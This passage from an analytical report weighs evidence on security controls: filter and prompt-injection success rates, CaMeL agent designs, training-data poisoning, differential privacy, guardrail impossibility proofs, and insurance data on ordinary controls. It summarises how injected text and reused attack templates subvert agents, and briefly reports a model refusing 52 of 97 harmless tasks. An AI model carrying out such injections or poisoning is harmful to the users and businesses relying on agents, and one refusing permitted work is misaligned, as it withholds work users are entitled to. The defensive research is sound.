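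Some filters do much better than the four in the table. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested a system of filters against jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden output from a model. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on some 198,000 attempts. The paper gives a discovery rate of 0.00505 for high-risk vulnerabilities. If that rate is per thousand attempts, the testers found one. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the filters would have refused 0.05% of queries. At that rate, the pump manufacturer's refund agent, which gets 500 complaints a day, would refuse one every four days. The filters needed 3.5% as much extra computing as the previous version.

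This result is consistent with the 12 failures. The testers were looking for ways a user could get forbidden output. An output filter can recognise some of that output by its content, but a fraudulent refund looks the same as a legitimate one.

Models have also become more resistant to prompt injection. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports that, on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.5% of cases and against its successor, Opus 5, in 2.0%. For the best model from another company, the rate was 16.5%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* describes a separate test of Opus 5 as a browser agent, in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were typical of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3%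 (at 95% confidence).

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, thinks the labs' training makes attacks much harder. He still would not deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts failed.

Caution can make a model less useful. In one security benchmark, Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks that contained no attack. The researchers suspect that it recognised the benchmark's style, so it may refuse less often in ordinary use.

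Attack success depends as much on the setting as on the model. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without additional safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. Buyers therefore need results for repeated attempts in the setting where the agent will work. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta publish and found that only Anthropic showed how the success rate rises with repeated attempts.

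### 500 attempts against a 99% filter

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts, and attackers make 500 independent ones, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others. The probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

On average, five get through. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 99% while a determined attacker was almost certain to succeed.

Real attempts aren't independent, and the true probability can be lower or higher. Sending the same message 500 times to a filter that always gives the same verdict amounts to one attempt, so the probability stays at 1%. Targets also differ. If attacks succeed half the time in a tenth of a test's scenarios and never in the rest, the average success rate is 5%. After 100 attempts per scenario, the formula for independent attempts would predict at least one success in 99% of scenarios, but the attacker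 would break only the vulnerable tenth.

Published results on repeated attempts show this effect. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the others from Schneier:

| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
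| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

Learning helps attackers. The best evidence comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its answer to the user showed no sign of it. The other nine checked only the action or only the answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

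The attempts were far from independent. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Of the 44 collected attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% also worked on each of the other models. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who has found one working message therefore has a better than 1% chance on the next attempt, and can share the message with others.

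Opus 4.5's failure rate varies with the test and with how failures are counted. It failed in 0.5% of attempts in the competition and in 4.7% on the benchmark in the table, which used stronger attacks. Participants in the competition broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as the frequency of real-life attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a stranger writing to a company usually lacks. But they had only one message to deceive the agent, while a real customer can reply.

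### Screening training data and differential privacy

These tests attacked finished models through their inputs, so they don't measure controls on training. One such control is screening, which means searching the training data for poisoned examples and removing them before training. Screening provides no guarantee unless the developer knows what share of the poisoned examples it finds, and an attacker who knows how it works can write documents that pass it.

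Screening can still make poisoning more expensive. In the experiment by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and others, 250 poisoned documents were enough. If a screen removed 99% of such documents, the attacker would have to plant 100 times as many:

250 / (1 − 0.99) = 25,000

Screening out poisoned documents would also remove harmless ones. The largest models in that experiment trained on the equivalent of 155 million documents of the same length. A screen that wrongly rejected 1% of them would discard about 1.55 million harmless documents to remove at most 250 harmful ones. A developer might accept this loss, but no team could check so many rejections by hand. The 99% figure is assumed, not measured. Nasr and colleagues list poisoning defences among those that researchers have repeatedly broken with stronger attacks than the original tests used.

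Differential privacy, the noise-adding method that NIST may include in its AI overlay, does come with a mathematical guarantee, provided that the developer also limits how much each record can influence training. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ in one person's record, and let S be any set of possible results of the training. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

P(result in S, trained on D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, trained on D′)

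In differential privacy, a small ε (epsilon) means that the model would have come out much the same without any one person's data. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in a hospital's training data. With ε = 1, nothing the attacker learns from the model can raise this to more than 73%. With ε = 8, the limit is 99.97%. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses differential privacy while offering almost no protection, so an auditor should ask for the value of ε.

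Differential privacy's guarantee doesn't depend on the attacker's method, so unlike a filter's success rate, it also holds against attackers who adapt. But it covers only what the model learned in training, so a document assistant can still leak a contract that retrieval has put into its prompt. The guarantee also weakens quickly when the same secret appears in many records, because ε grows with the number of those records. For the same reason, it offers no useful protection against 250 poisoned documents.

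The noise makes the model less accurate, especially about rare cases. If the sixty-person firm fine-tuned its chatbot on the payroll file with a small ε, the chatbot couldn't reliably reveal anyone's salary to a colleague, or even to the employee who earns it. The firm would do better to keep the file out of training.

### CaMeL and other designs that separate instructions from data

Some defences assume that any outside text may be malicious, instead of trying to recognise attacks. CaMeL, a 2025 design for AI agents, does this by dividing the work between two models. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check each action against rules before carrying it out.

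In the refund agent, the planning model would write a program that reads the complaint, looks up the order, checks whether it qualifies and issues the refund. Hidden text in the complaint, however it is worded, could not add a step such as sending customer data to a stranger, because the planning model never reads the complaint.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where a central agent hands work to specialised ones. They used five language models and 949 attack cases for each:

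| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With their extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

The few attacks that still succeeded show that a system can be insecure even when each of its parts is secure. One agent correctly treated outside text as data, but then included it in a request to another agent, which took the request as an instruction from its user. The extended version closed this gap by sending instructions and data between agents separately.

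The attacks came from a fixed benchmark, so they weren't adapted to get past CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues don't take this as proof that it would resist stronger ones. A fixed test is still less misleading for CaMeL than for a filter, because CaMeL doesn't rely on recognising familiar attacks. An adaptive attacker would look for mistakes in the software that enforces the separation. That software has at least one, which is that its tracking can miss that a value depends indirectly on untrusted data.

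CaMeL makes an agent much less useful than a filter does. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, the rate fell by 13.4 points. The extended version of CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. If a database had no data for the requested month, an ordinary agent could look elsewhere, but a CaMeL agent could do so only if its plan included a step for that case.

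The loss is greater for agents that operate a computer through its screen, because they normally look at the screen before every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model write out in advance what to do in many possible situations. Of the 109 benchmark tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without protection, it completed 31 (28%) at the first attempt with the isolated design, and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. The 57% figure assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked.

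Even a plan that nobody can change may lead to a bad result if its input data are false. Foerster and colleagues showed that misleading content on a web page could push the agent into the wrong branch of its plan, for example by making it click on an advertisement. They tried two ways of cross-checking what the agent saw, and attacks got past both. The refund agent could still pay out on a stranger's order number, so the manufacturer would need a rule that the order must belong to the complaining customer. CaMeL can enforce such rules, though Peters-Gill and colleagues switched them off in their tests to measure the separation alone.

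### NIST's proof about fixed guardrails

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Guardrails are the rules and filters that keep an AI system within a policy. Vassilev, lead author of NIST's attack taxonomy, gives the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026.

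The theorem concerns a checker C, which receives a statement T and a proposed proof p. C(T, p) equals 1 if T is true and p is a proof that the checker can verify. The theorem states that for every checker of a policy there is a true statement T such that

C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p

Some true statement about the prompts the policy forbids has no proof that the checker can verify. The main version of this result assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power and prompts of any length, so there are infinitely many forbidden prompts. Another version is meant for real systems, which limit prompt length.

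The argument adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931. It uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n", which is true for infinitely many forbidden prompts because there are only finitely many programs up to length n. If the checker could verify this statement for one of those prompts, a program could search through all prompts and proofs until it found such a case, then output x. Writing down n takes only about log₂ n bits, so for a large n this search program would be shorter than n. That would contradict the statement the checker had verified, so the checker can never verify such a statement.

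Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, and NIST repeats this in its announcement. The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The theorem's unprovable statement is about the length of the programs that can output a prompt, while a filter only has to decide whether to block the prompt. In the proof, that prompt comes from the set that the policy blocks. A filter that blocks everything is a counterexample, because the theorem applies to it and no prompt gets past it.

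Other results give better reasons to doubt that a useful filter can be perfect. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a model that can produce every possible text, a filter can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted only if some algorithm can always decide what the policy forbids. No such algorithm exists for a policy like "never output a program that will do something harmful when it runs", so every filter for that policy makes infinitely many mistakes. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for defences wrapped around a model, provided that they leave harmless uses intact and are continuous in the mathematical sense, which rules out sudden jumps in how they treat similar inputs.

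Filters may still be useful. Amer and colleagues stress that a filter's mistakes can be extremely rare in use even if infinitely many are possible. If the length of the output is limited, a perfect filter exists in principle because every forbidden text could be listed, but nobody could write out that list in practice.

These results are a reason to reword some entries in a control catalogue rather than delete them. A requirement that a system never produce harmful output may be impossible to meet by inspecting the output. Amer and colleagues recommend instead stating a tolerated error rate and the kinds of use and attacker it applies to. ETSI's requirement to withstand adversarial attacks would be easier to audit if it were written this way.

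Software can perfectly enforce rules about named actions if it can monitor and block every action. The manufacturer can enforce "no refund above €100 without approval" perfectly, but not "no refund to a customer who is lying".

NIST concludes from the proof that organisations should keep searching for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible even without the proof. SP 800-53 already includes penetration testing and contingency planning, so the main change would be to keep repeating the tests instead of stopping once a filter passes.

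A simple formula from Amer and colleagues shows why limiting damage belongs next to filtering. If a share α of uses comes from attackers, who succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, then

expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ

Suppose one complaint in 1,000 is an attack and 5% of attacks get past the filter. With 500 complaints a day and a limit of €100 per refund, the manufacturer would lose an average of about €2.50 a day to attacks. If the agent could pay out €20,000 at a time, the average loss would be €500 a day with the same filter.

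## Do ordinary security controls and certificates reduce incidents?

Researchers can attack an AI agent a thousand times in an afternoon, but a company may go years without a serious incident. Finding out whether a control prevents incidents therefore takes data from many companies. Ordinary IT security has such data, mostly from insurers and business surveys, and they are the closest available guide to what AI frameworks could achieve. The evidence is much stronger for a few well-maintained controls, such as prompt software updates, than for whole frameworks.

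### Eighteen studies of real organisations

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed studies that link security controls to outcomes. It included only studies that used data from systems exposed to real attackers and measured something that mattered to the whole organisation, such as an insurance claim. It excluded studies from before 2017 because attackers have changed their methods since then. This left 18 studies, 11 from industry and seven from universities.

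The studies measured different things, so Woods and Seymour compared how controls ranked within each study instead of averaging the effects. Reducing the attack surface (the parts of an organisation's systems that an attacker can reach) ranked first. A company can do this by closing network ports or removing services it doesn't need. Installing security updates quickly ranked second. Companies with multi-factor authentication, monitoring and identity management also had fewer incidents.

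Attack surface may rank first partly because it reflects the size of the business. In one study of web hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Size isn't a security control, since a hosting company can't get rid of its customers to be safer.

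Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. For example, in one study of ransomware, victims with backups were about as likely to pay the ransom as victims without them. But 65% of victims that could recover paid, compared with 84% of those that couldn't.

The review contains little evidence on internal controls such as least privilege, because many researchers study companies by scanning their systems from the internet. These scans reveal open ports and outdated software but not who may read which file. Woods and Seymour warn against taking the lack of evidence as a sign that such controls don't work.

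### Insurers' questionnaires

Companies that apply for cyber insurance usually answer questions about their security, and an insurer or broker can compare the answers with claims. The insurance broker Marsh did this in 2023 for 11 controls. For each one it calculated

ratio = P(claim, without the control) / P(claim, with the control)

A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control were twice as likely to make a claim. Woods and Seymour report these results:

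| Control | Ratio | Reduction in claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening (secure settings, fewer functions) | 5.58 | 82% |
| Privileged access management | 2.92 | 66% |
| Monitoring of computers and other devices | 2.23 | 55% |
| Security training | 1.76 | 43% |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | 36% |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | 31% |

If these effects were separate, a company with all six controls would be about 144 times less likely to make a claim than a company with none:

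5.58 × 2.92 × 2.23 × 1.76 × 1.56 × 1.44 ≈ 144

That is hard to believe. More likely, the same well-run companies answered yes to most of the questions, so each control's measured effect includes the effects of the others. Marsh tested the controls one at a time, so it couldn't separate them.

Ransomware victims that used multi-factor authentication were also less likely to pay the ransom (69% paid, compared with 81% of victims that didn't use it). A second login step doesn't help restore an encrypted server, so the companies that used it probably also had better recovery plans.

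Other insurers have studied how claims vary with the technology companies use. Coalition found that policyholders with software that its maker no longer updates were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. At-Bay reported claims from 0.19% of companies that used Microsoft's Exchange email software and 0.07% of those that used Google's cloud email. Exchange users were nearly three times as likely to make a claim, but the difference was only 12 companies in 10,000.

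### Why multi-factor authentication protects accounts better than companies

Multi-factor authentication had the smallest effect of all 11 controls in Marsh's data, yet a Microsoft study found that it reduced an account's risk of compromise by 99%. Both results could be right, because an attacker needs only one account to get into a company, and companies often forget to require multi-factor authentication on some of theirs.

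Suppose each account at the sixty-person firm has a 5% chance per year of being compromised, and multi-factor authentication reduces this to 0.05%. If the accounts are independent, the chance that an attacker gets into at least one is

- no protection: 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%
- protection on all 60 accounts: 1 − 0.9995⁶⁰ ≈ 3%
- protection on 57 accounts: 1 − 0.95³ × 0.9995⁵⁷ ≈ 17%

The firm could truthfully tell its insurer that it uses multi-factor authentication, even though three forgotten accounts make it more than five times as likely to have a break-in. The real risk could be higher because attackers look for weak accounts.

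Woods and Seymour suggest both this explanation and the possibility that Marsh has larger clients, whose attackers have the resources to get past a second login step. In a Google study, device-based authentication stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing but only 76% of targeted attacks.

### What does the 92% figure for Cyber Essentials measure?

Cyber Essentials is a UK government certificate for five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. At the basic level, a company assesses itself and a certification body checks its answers. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an outside assessor tests the company's systems. Companies received 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, about three quarters of them at the basic level (Muncaster, 2026, *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*).

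The government's main evidence for the scheme is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. An earlier figure of 80% came from comparing 2022 claims by certified and uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy.

The problem is that careful companies may be more likely to get certified, which statisticians call selection bias. Suppose careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim, careless ones have a 5% chance, and the certificate has no effect at all. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of the others are, the chances of a claim are

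certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%

uncertified: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 5% = 4.2%

A useless certificate would then seem to prevent two thirds of claims.

There are signs of such a difference in *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned. Current and former certificate holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 among organisations that had never held one. They also thought they would very likely have put the controls in place without the scheme.

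But carefulness alone probably can't explain a gap of 92%. Even if every certified company were careful and every other company careless, the careless ones would have to be 12.5 times as likely to make a claim (1 / 0.08) to produce that gap, but the largest ratio in Marsh's data was 5.58.

The insurance itself may account for some of the rest. IASME, which runs the scheme, says in *Cyber Liability Insurance* that a certified UK organisation with a turnover below £20 million is entitled to £25,000 of cover if the certificate applies to the whole organisation. Organisations that got a policy with their certificate may be more likely to forget they have it than those that bought the same policy separately. If the comparison includes these bundled policies, some of the gap in claims may come from incidents that nobody claimed for.

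The government has been too confident about this evidence. In October 2024, a minister said in a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that "we can now prove" that the scheme works, and cited the 92% figure. DSIT's evaluation, published the same day, didn't try to measure successful attacks, because they can be infrequent and organisations may not report them. In December 2025, the minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged in a parliamentary answer (Narayan, 2025, *Cybercrime*) that the government has no data on whether certified organisations reported an incident, but repeated the 92% figure without giving the number of policies or claims behind it.

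DSIT's evaluation also cites a study in which the five controls dealt with 99% of vulnerabilities. Researchers picked 200 known vulnerabilities at random and checked them on paper against four imaginary companies. Woods and Seymour describe a later version in which 137 of the vulnerabilities could have affected the companies, and the controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of those. The researchers assumed that companies install updates on time, which many don't. The random sample also differs from real attacks, in which attackers choose the vulnerabilities that work best.

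Researchers could test the scheme better without changing it. In the DSIT survey, 35% of certificate holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. These companies certified to meet a requirement rather than because they were unusually careful. Comparing their claims before and after certification with those of similar companies that had no such contract would therefore remove much of the selection bias.

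### Attacked companies buy more security

Another problem is reverse causation, where an incident leads an organisation to add controls. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) measured this directly. It matched 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industries, and counted the security products each used before and after the attacks.

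| Average per organisation | Attacked | Not attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Security products, 2018 | 2.43 | 2.46 |
| Security products, 2022 | 6.51 | 5.11 |
| Cybersecurity Framework functions covered, 2018 | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| Cybersecurity Framework functions covered, 2022 | 2.42 | 1.93 |

Someone with only the 2022 figures would find that the attacked organisations had more security, and might conclude that it doesn't work. The 2018 figures show that the two groups started out almost the same. By 2022, the attacked organisations had added about half a function more than the others. (Their larger increase in the number of products could be due to chance.)

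In the 2018 figures, the organisations that had no known attack later owned no more security products than the victims did. This fits Woods and Seymour's view that how an organisation maintains its systems matters more than what it buys. But the number of products is a crude measure of security, and some organisations in the comparison group may have had attacks they never disclosed.

The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey*, which follows the same organisations over several years, found the same reaction to attacks. Organisations that had an incident with a tangible impact were more likely to improve on all five Cyber Essentials controls afterwards. Minor incidents led to no clear change.

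### The Israeli survey

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to remove reverse causation with statistics. They used an official Israeli survey from 2020–21 in which companies reported which of 20 controls they had and whether they had needed to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months. In a simple regression on 993 companies, each additional control was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an attack.

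Gandal and colleagues then used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects attacks only by changing how many controls a company has. Israel's cyber directorate had published security guidance in June 2017, well before the period the survey asked about. Companies that fully implemented the guidance had probably added controls before any attack in that period, so the researchers compared them with companies that knew about the guidance but hadn't fully implemented it.

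The comparison focused on six basic controls, including strong passwords, prompt updates and two-factor authentication. After adjustment for size, industry and other characteristics, the companies that implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six. The published results imply that they were also 5.8 points less likely to have handled an attack. The method attributes this whole difference to the controls:

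effect of the six controls = −5.8 / 15.4 ≈ −0.38

or 38 percentage points. For large companies with high revenue, e-commerce and cloud services, the estimated chance of an attack falls from 80% to 42%.

The estimated 38-point reduction is large but uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 81 points to an increase of 5. It also can't apply to every company. Only 20% of small companies with low revenue and little internet presence had handled an attack, so subtracting 38 points would give them a negative probability.

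The result also depends on the assumption that the guidance affected attacks only through the number of controls. Gandal and colleagues interpret full implementation as a sign of vigilance. A vigilant company probably also configures its controls better and monitors its staff's accounts more closely, and the estimate would wrongly include those benefits in the effect of the six controls. They argue that their estimate is more likely to be too low, because some companies may have implemented the guidance after an attack. Both errors are possible, and nobody knows which is larger.

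The survey question also covered attempts that failed, and only about 10% of the companies that had handled an attack reported any harm. The study therefore gives some evidence that basic controls reduce the attacks a company has to deal with, but it couldn't test whether they reduce the damage.

Studies of American hospitals show why the timing of security investment matters. According to Gandal and colleagues, one study found more breaches at hospitals that invested more in security. Another separated investments made before a breach from those made afterwards, and found that hospitals that invested early were less likely to be breached later.

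### Better monitoring finds more incidents

Suppose a company has ten intrusions a year and notices two of them. It installs better monitoring, which stops half of the intrusions and detects 80% of the rest. The company now has five intrusions a year and notices four, so its incident reports have doubled even though its security has improved a lot.

Detection bias affects most surveys. The UK's Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/2026, which ccinfo.nl reproduces, includes only breaches and attacks that organisations could identify and were willing to report. 43% of businesses in the survey reported at least one. A business that reported none may have had none, or may not have been checking for them.

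Insurance claims are less vulnerable to this because they normally involve a loss that the company has noticed. But they leave out other incidents, such as data thefts that nobody has discovered.

### Studies of ISO/IEC 27001

Several studies of certification to ISO/IEC 27001, the general standard for managing security, measure share prices instead of incidents. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* found that prices rose after 111 companies announced a certificate. But Gandal and colleagues report that Malliouris and Simpson (2019), in *The stock market impact of information security*, found that certification was associated with a fall. Neither result shows whether attackers got in less often, since investors may be reacting to the cost of certification or the new customers it could bring.

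Gandal and colleagues also mention a more relevant study of the technical security of certified Norwegian electricity grid operators. Its results were mixed.

Certifiers have an interest in better news. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015* is a white paper from an organisation that sells certification. The statement in its title may be true and still mean very little. PECB's own figures put the number of certified companies worldwide at about 24,000 in 2014. Even compared with only the 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses in the UK today, that is 0.4%. If certificates had no effect and attackers picked companies at random, the chance of finding no certified company among 40 victims would be

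(1 − 0.004)⁴⁰ ≈ 85%

Large companies are more likely both to have a certificate and to appear on a list of the largest breaches, so the real chance is lower. But a list of victims isn't enough to calculate an incident rate, because it leaves out the certified and uncertified companies that had no breach. A student thesis by Pandey, which compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches, has the same limitation.

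A certificate for a management system doesn't guarantee that an organisation has the basic controls in place. In DSIT's evaluation, 42% of 53 organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls.

### Which studies deal with which bias?

In *SoK*, a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme warn that simple statistical relationships can lead to spurious results. More elaborate designs remove some biases but not others:

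| Design | Selection bias | Reverse causation | Detection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims of certified and uncertified companies | Remains | Reduced if the certificate came first | Reduced |
| Questionnaire answers and later claims | Remains | Reduced | Reduced |
| Single survey | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Survey with an instrumental variable | Removed if the instrument is valid | Removed if the instrument is valid | Remains |
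| Matched companies before and after an event | Reduced | Visible from the order of events | Remains |
| Randomised trial | Removed | Removed | Removed if both groups are measured alike |

None of these designs prevents a publisher from holding back bad results. Microsoft and Google each studied their own authentication, and would have had little reason to publish results showing that it failed. However, Woods and Seymour point out that their top-ranked controls are hard to sell. An IT team can close ports and install updates by following free advice, so a review distorted by commercial interests would probably have favoured expensive products.

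None of the 18 studies in their review was a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets a control. A single company could run such a trial of phishing training. It could train a random half of its employees, send everyone the same harmless fake phishing email, and compare how many in each group clicked. Because chance decided who was trained, the trained employees would not have been more careful to begin with.

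But clicks aren't incidents. Suppose the training reduces the share of employees who click from 12% to 10%, and a criminal then sends a phishing email to 50 of them. The chance that at least one clicks falls only from 99.8% to 99.5%:

1 − 0.88⁵⁰ ≈ 99.8%

1 − 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 99.5%

The training would have worked by its own measure and barely changed the company's risk.

To measure incidents, researchers would have to assign controls to whole companies, and incidents are rare. If p₁ and p₂ are the claim rates without and with a control, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting the difference (at the usual 5% significance level) needs roughly this many companies in each group:

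n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

At-Bay's average claim rate was 0.12%. A trial would need about 39,000 companies in each group, or 78,000 in total, to detect the effect of a control that halves this rate. That is more than the number of Cyber Essentials certificates awarded in a year. A trial among higher-risk companies could be smaller, but would still be a major project.

### A few controls or a whole framework?

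The strongest evidence is for reducing what attackers can reach and installing updates quickly. Both rank near the top in studies that use different methods, and there are good technical reasons to expect them to work. Multi-factor authentication clearly protects accounts, but how well it protects a company depends on how completely the company applies it.

None of this evidence compares organisations with and without the full SP 800-53 moderate baseline. Cyber Essentials comes closest to a framework with outcome data, but it covers only five areas of control. Researchers at Indiana University faced this problem when designing a security assessment for local governments. According to CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls*, they couldn't reasonably apply any existing control standard in full, so they collected what systematic studies they could find.

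Data on how attackers get in also support starting with ordinary controls. In the UK National Cyber Security Centre's 2026 review, 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: a flaw in an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or a remote access service (Hinton, 2026, *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses*). Ordinary controls address all four, but the 88% figure doesn't show how many of the victims already had those controls.

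This is a strong reason for an organisation securing an AI system not to skip the foundational layer. Multi-factor authentication, which NIST's AI outline and ETSI's AI standard both leave out, is among the controls with the best evidence. The evidence also suggests that the pump manufacturer should first find out which of its systems are reachable from the internet and close those it doesn't need, then speed up its updates and protect every account, and then restrict its administrator accounts. Administrator accounts come next because privileged access management ranked second in Marsh's data, and it is also the closest these studies come to testing least privilege.

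The manufacturer should also measure the results of its controls instead of only recording that they exist. The number of accounts without multi-factor authentication is more informative than a statement that the company uses it. For updates, a useful measure is how many days it takes to fix a flaw that criminals are already exploiting.

Woods and Seymour go further and argue that governments shouldn't make specific controls compulsory. A law requiring companies to fix every vulnerability within a set number of days would waste effort, because attackers never exploit about 95% of them. They prefer services such as the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, which helps companies decide what to fix first. This is a good argument against blanket rules, but a weaker one against a rule that covers only the catalogue, because that rule would direct effort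 to the flaws that matter most.

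## Does following an AI security framework reduce incidents?

No published study seems to compare incident rates between organisations that follow an AI security framework and those that don't. By contrast, Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies that linked ordinary IT security controls to outcomes such as insurance claims. Research on AI frameworks includes surveys that compare companies on related measures and studies that check the frameworks' texts against past failures. Insurers and certification bodies are well placed to know more, but none appears to have published incident rates for companies with and without an AI certificate.

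Most research on AI security has not examined whether frameworks reduce incidents. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI* found 415 documents in 2024, 323 of them academic papers, and identified attacks and defences as the two main themes in the research. The UK government's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* describes 23 cases, a mixture of real attacks and theoretical demonstrations. Such cases can show that an attack is possible, but not how often a framework prevents it.

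Shadow AI Watch (2026), a newsletter, states that organisations with structured AI oversight report 45% fewer AI-related security incidents. It credits a compilation by Practical DevSecOps, a training company, which draws on IBM, Gartner, the FBI and others. The newsletter names an original source for many of its other figures but not for this one, so readers can't tell who compared which organisations or what counted as oversight. Without the underlying study, the figure is very weak evidence that following a framework reduces incidents.

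### Surveys that compare companies

A survey commissioned by the risk consultancy Kroll in late 2025 comes closest to a real comparison. It covered 1,000 cybersecurity decision-makers at companies with yearly revenues of at least $50 million. Among organisations with very low cyber maturity, 89% had experienced a security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years, compared with 54% of those with very high maturity.

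Cyber maturity describes how well developed an organisation's security is in general, so the survey didn't test an AI framework. Among the mature organisations, 69% also had a central AI platform strategy with security controls, compared with 39% of the least mature. The survey results therefore don't show how much of any effect comes from ordinary security and how much from the AI controls.

Mature organisations notice more of their incidents, which should make them look worse, yet they reported far fewer. This supports a link between maturity and fewer incidents. But a manager who has just dealt with an incident may describe the company's security as immature because of it. Kroll, which sells security services, concludes that strong foundations "directly translate" into AI security. That is plausible, but a single survey can't establish it, and more than half of the most mature organisations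 still had an incident.

Teleport (2026), which sells access management software, found a larger difference in a smaller survey of 205 security leaders. Organisations that gave their AI systems too much access had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that applied least privilege. This ratio of 4.5 is well above the 2.92 that Marsh found for privileged access management in ordinary insurance data.

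The 17% probably represents about ten organisations. According to ohsem.me, which reposted the findings, 59% of all respondents reported or suspected an AI-related incident. If every organisation belonged to one of the two groups, the share x with too much access follows from

0.76x + 0.17(1 − x) = 0.59

which gives x ≈ 71%. That leaves about 60 organisations with least privilege, ten of which had an incident. The gap is still too large to be chance, but the organisations may differ in other ways.

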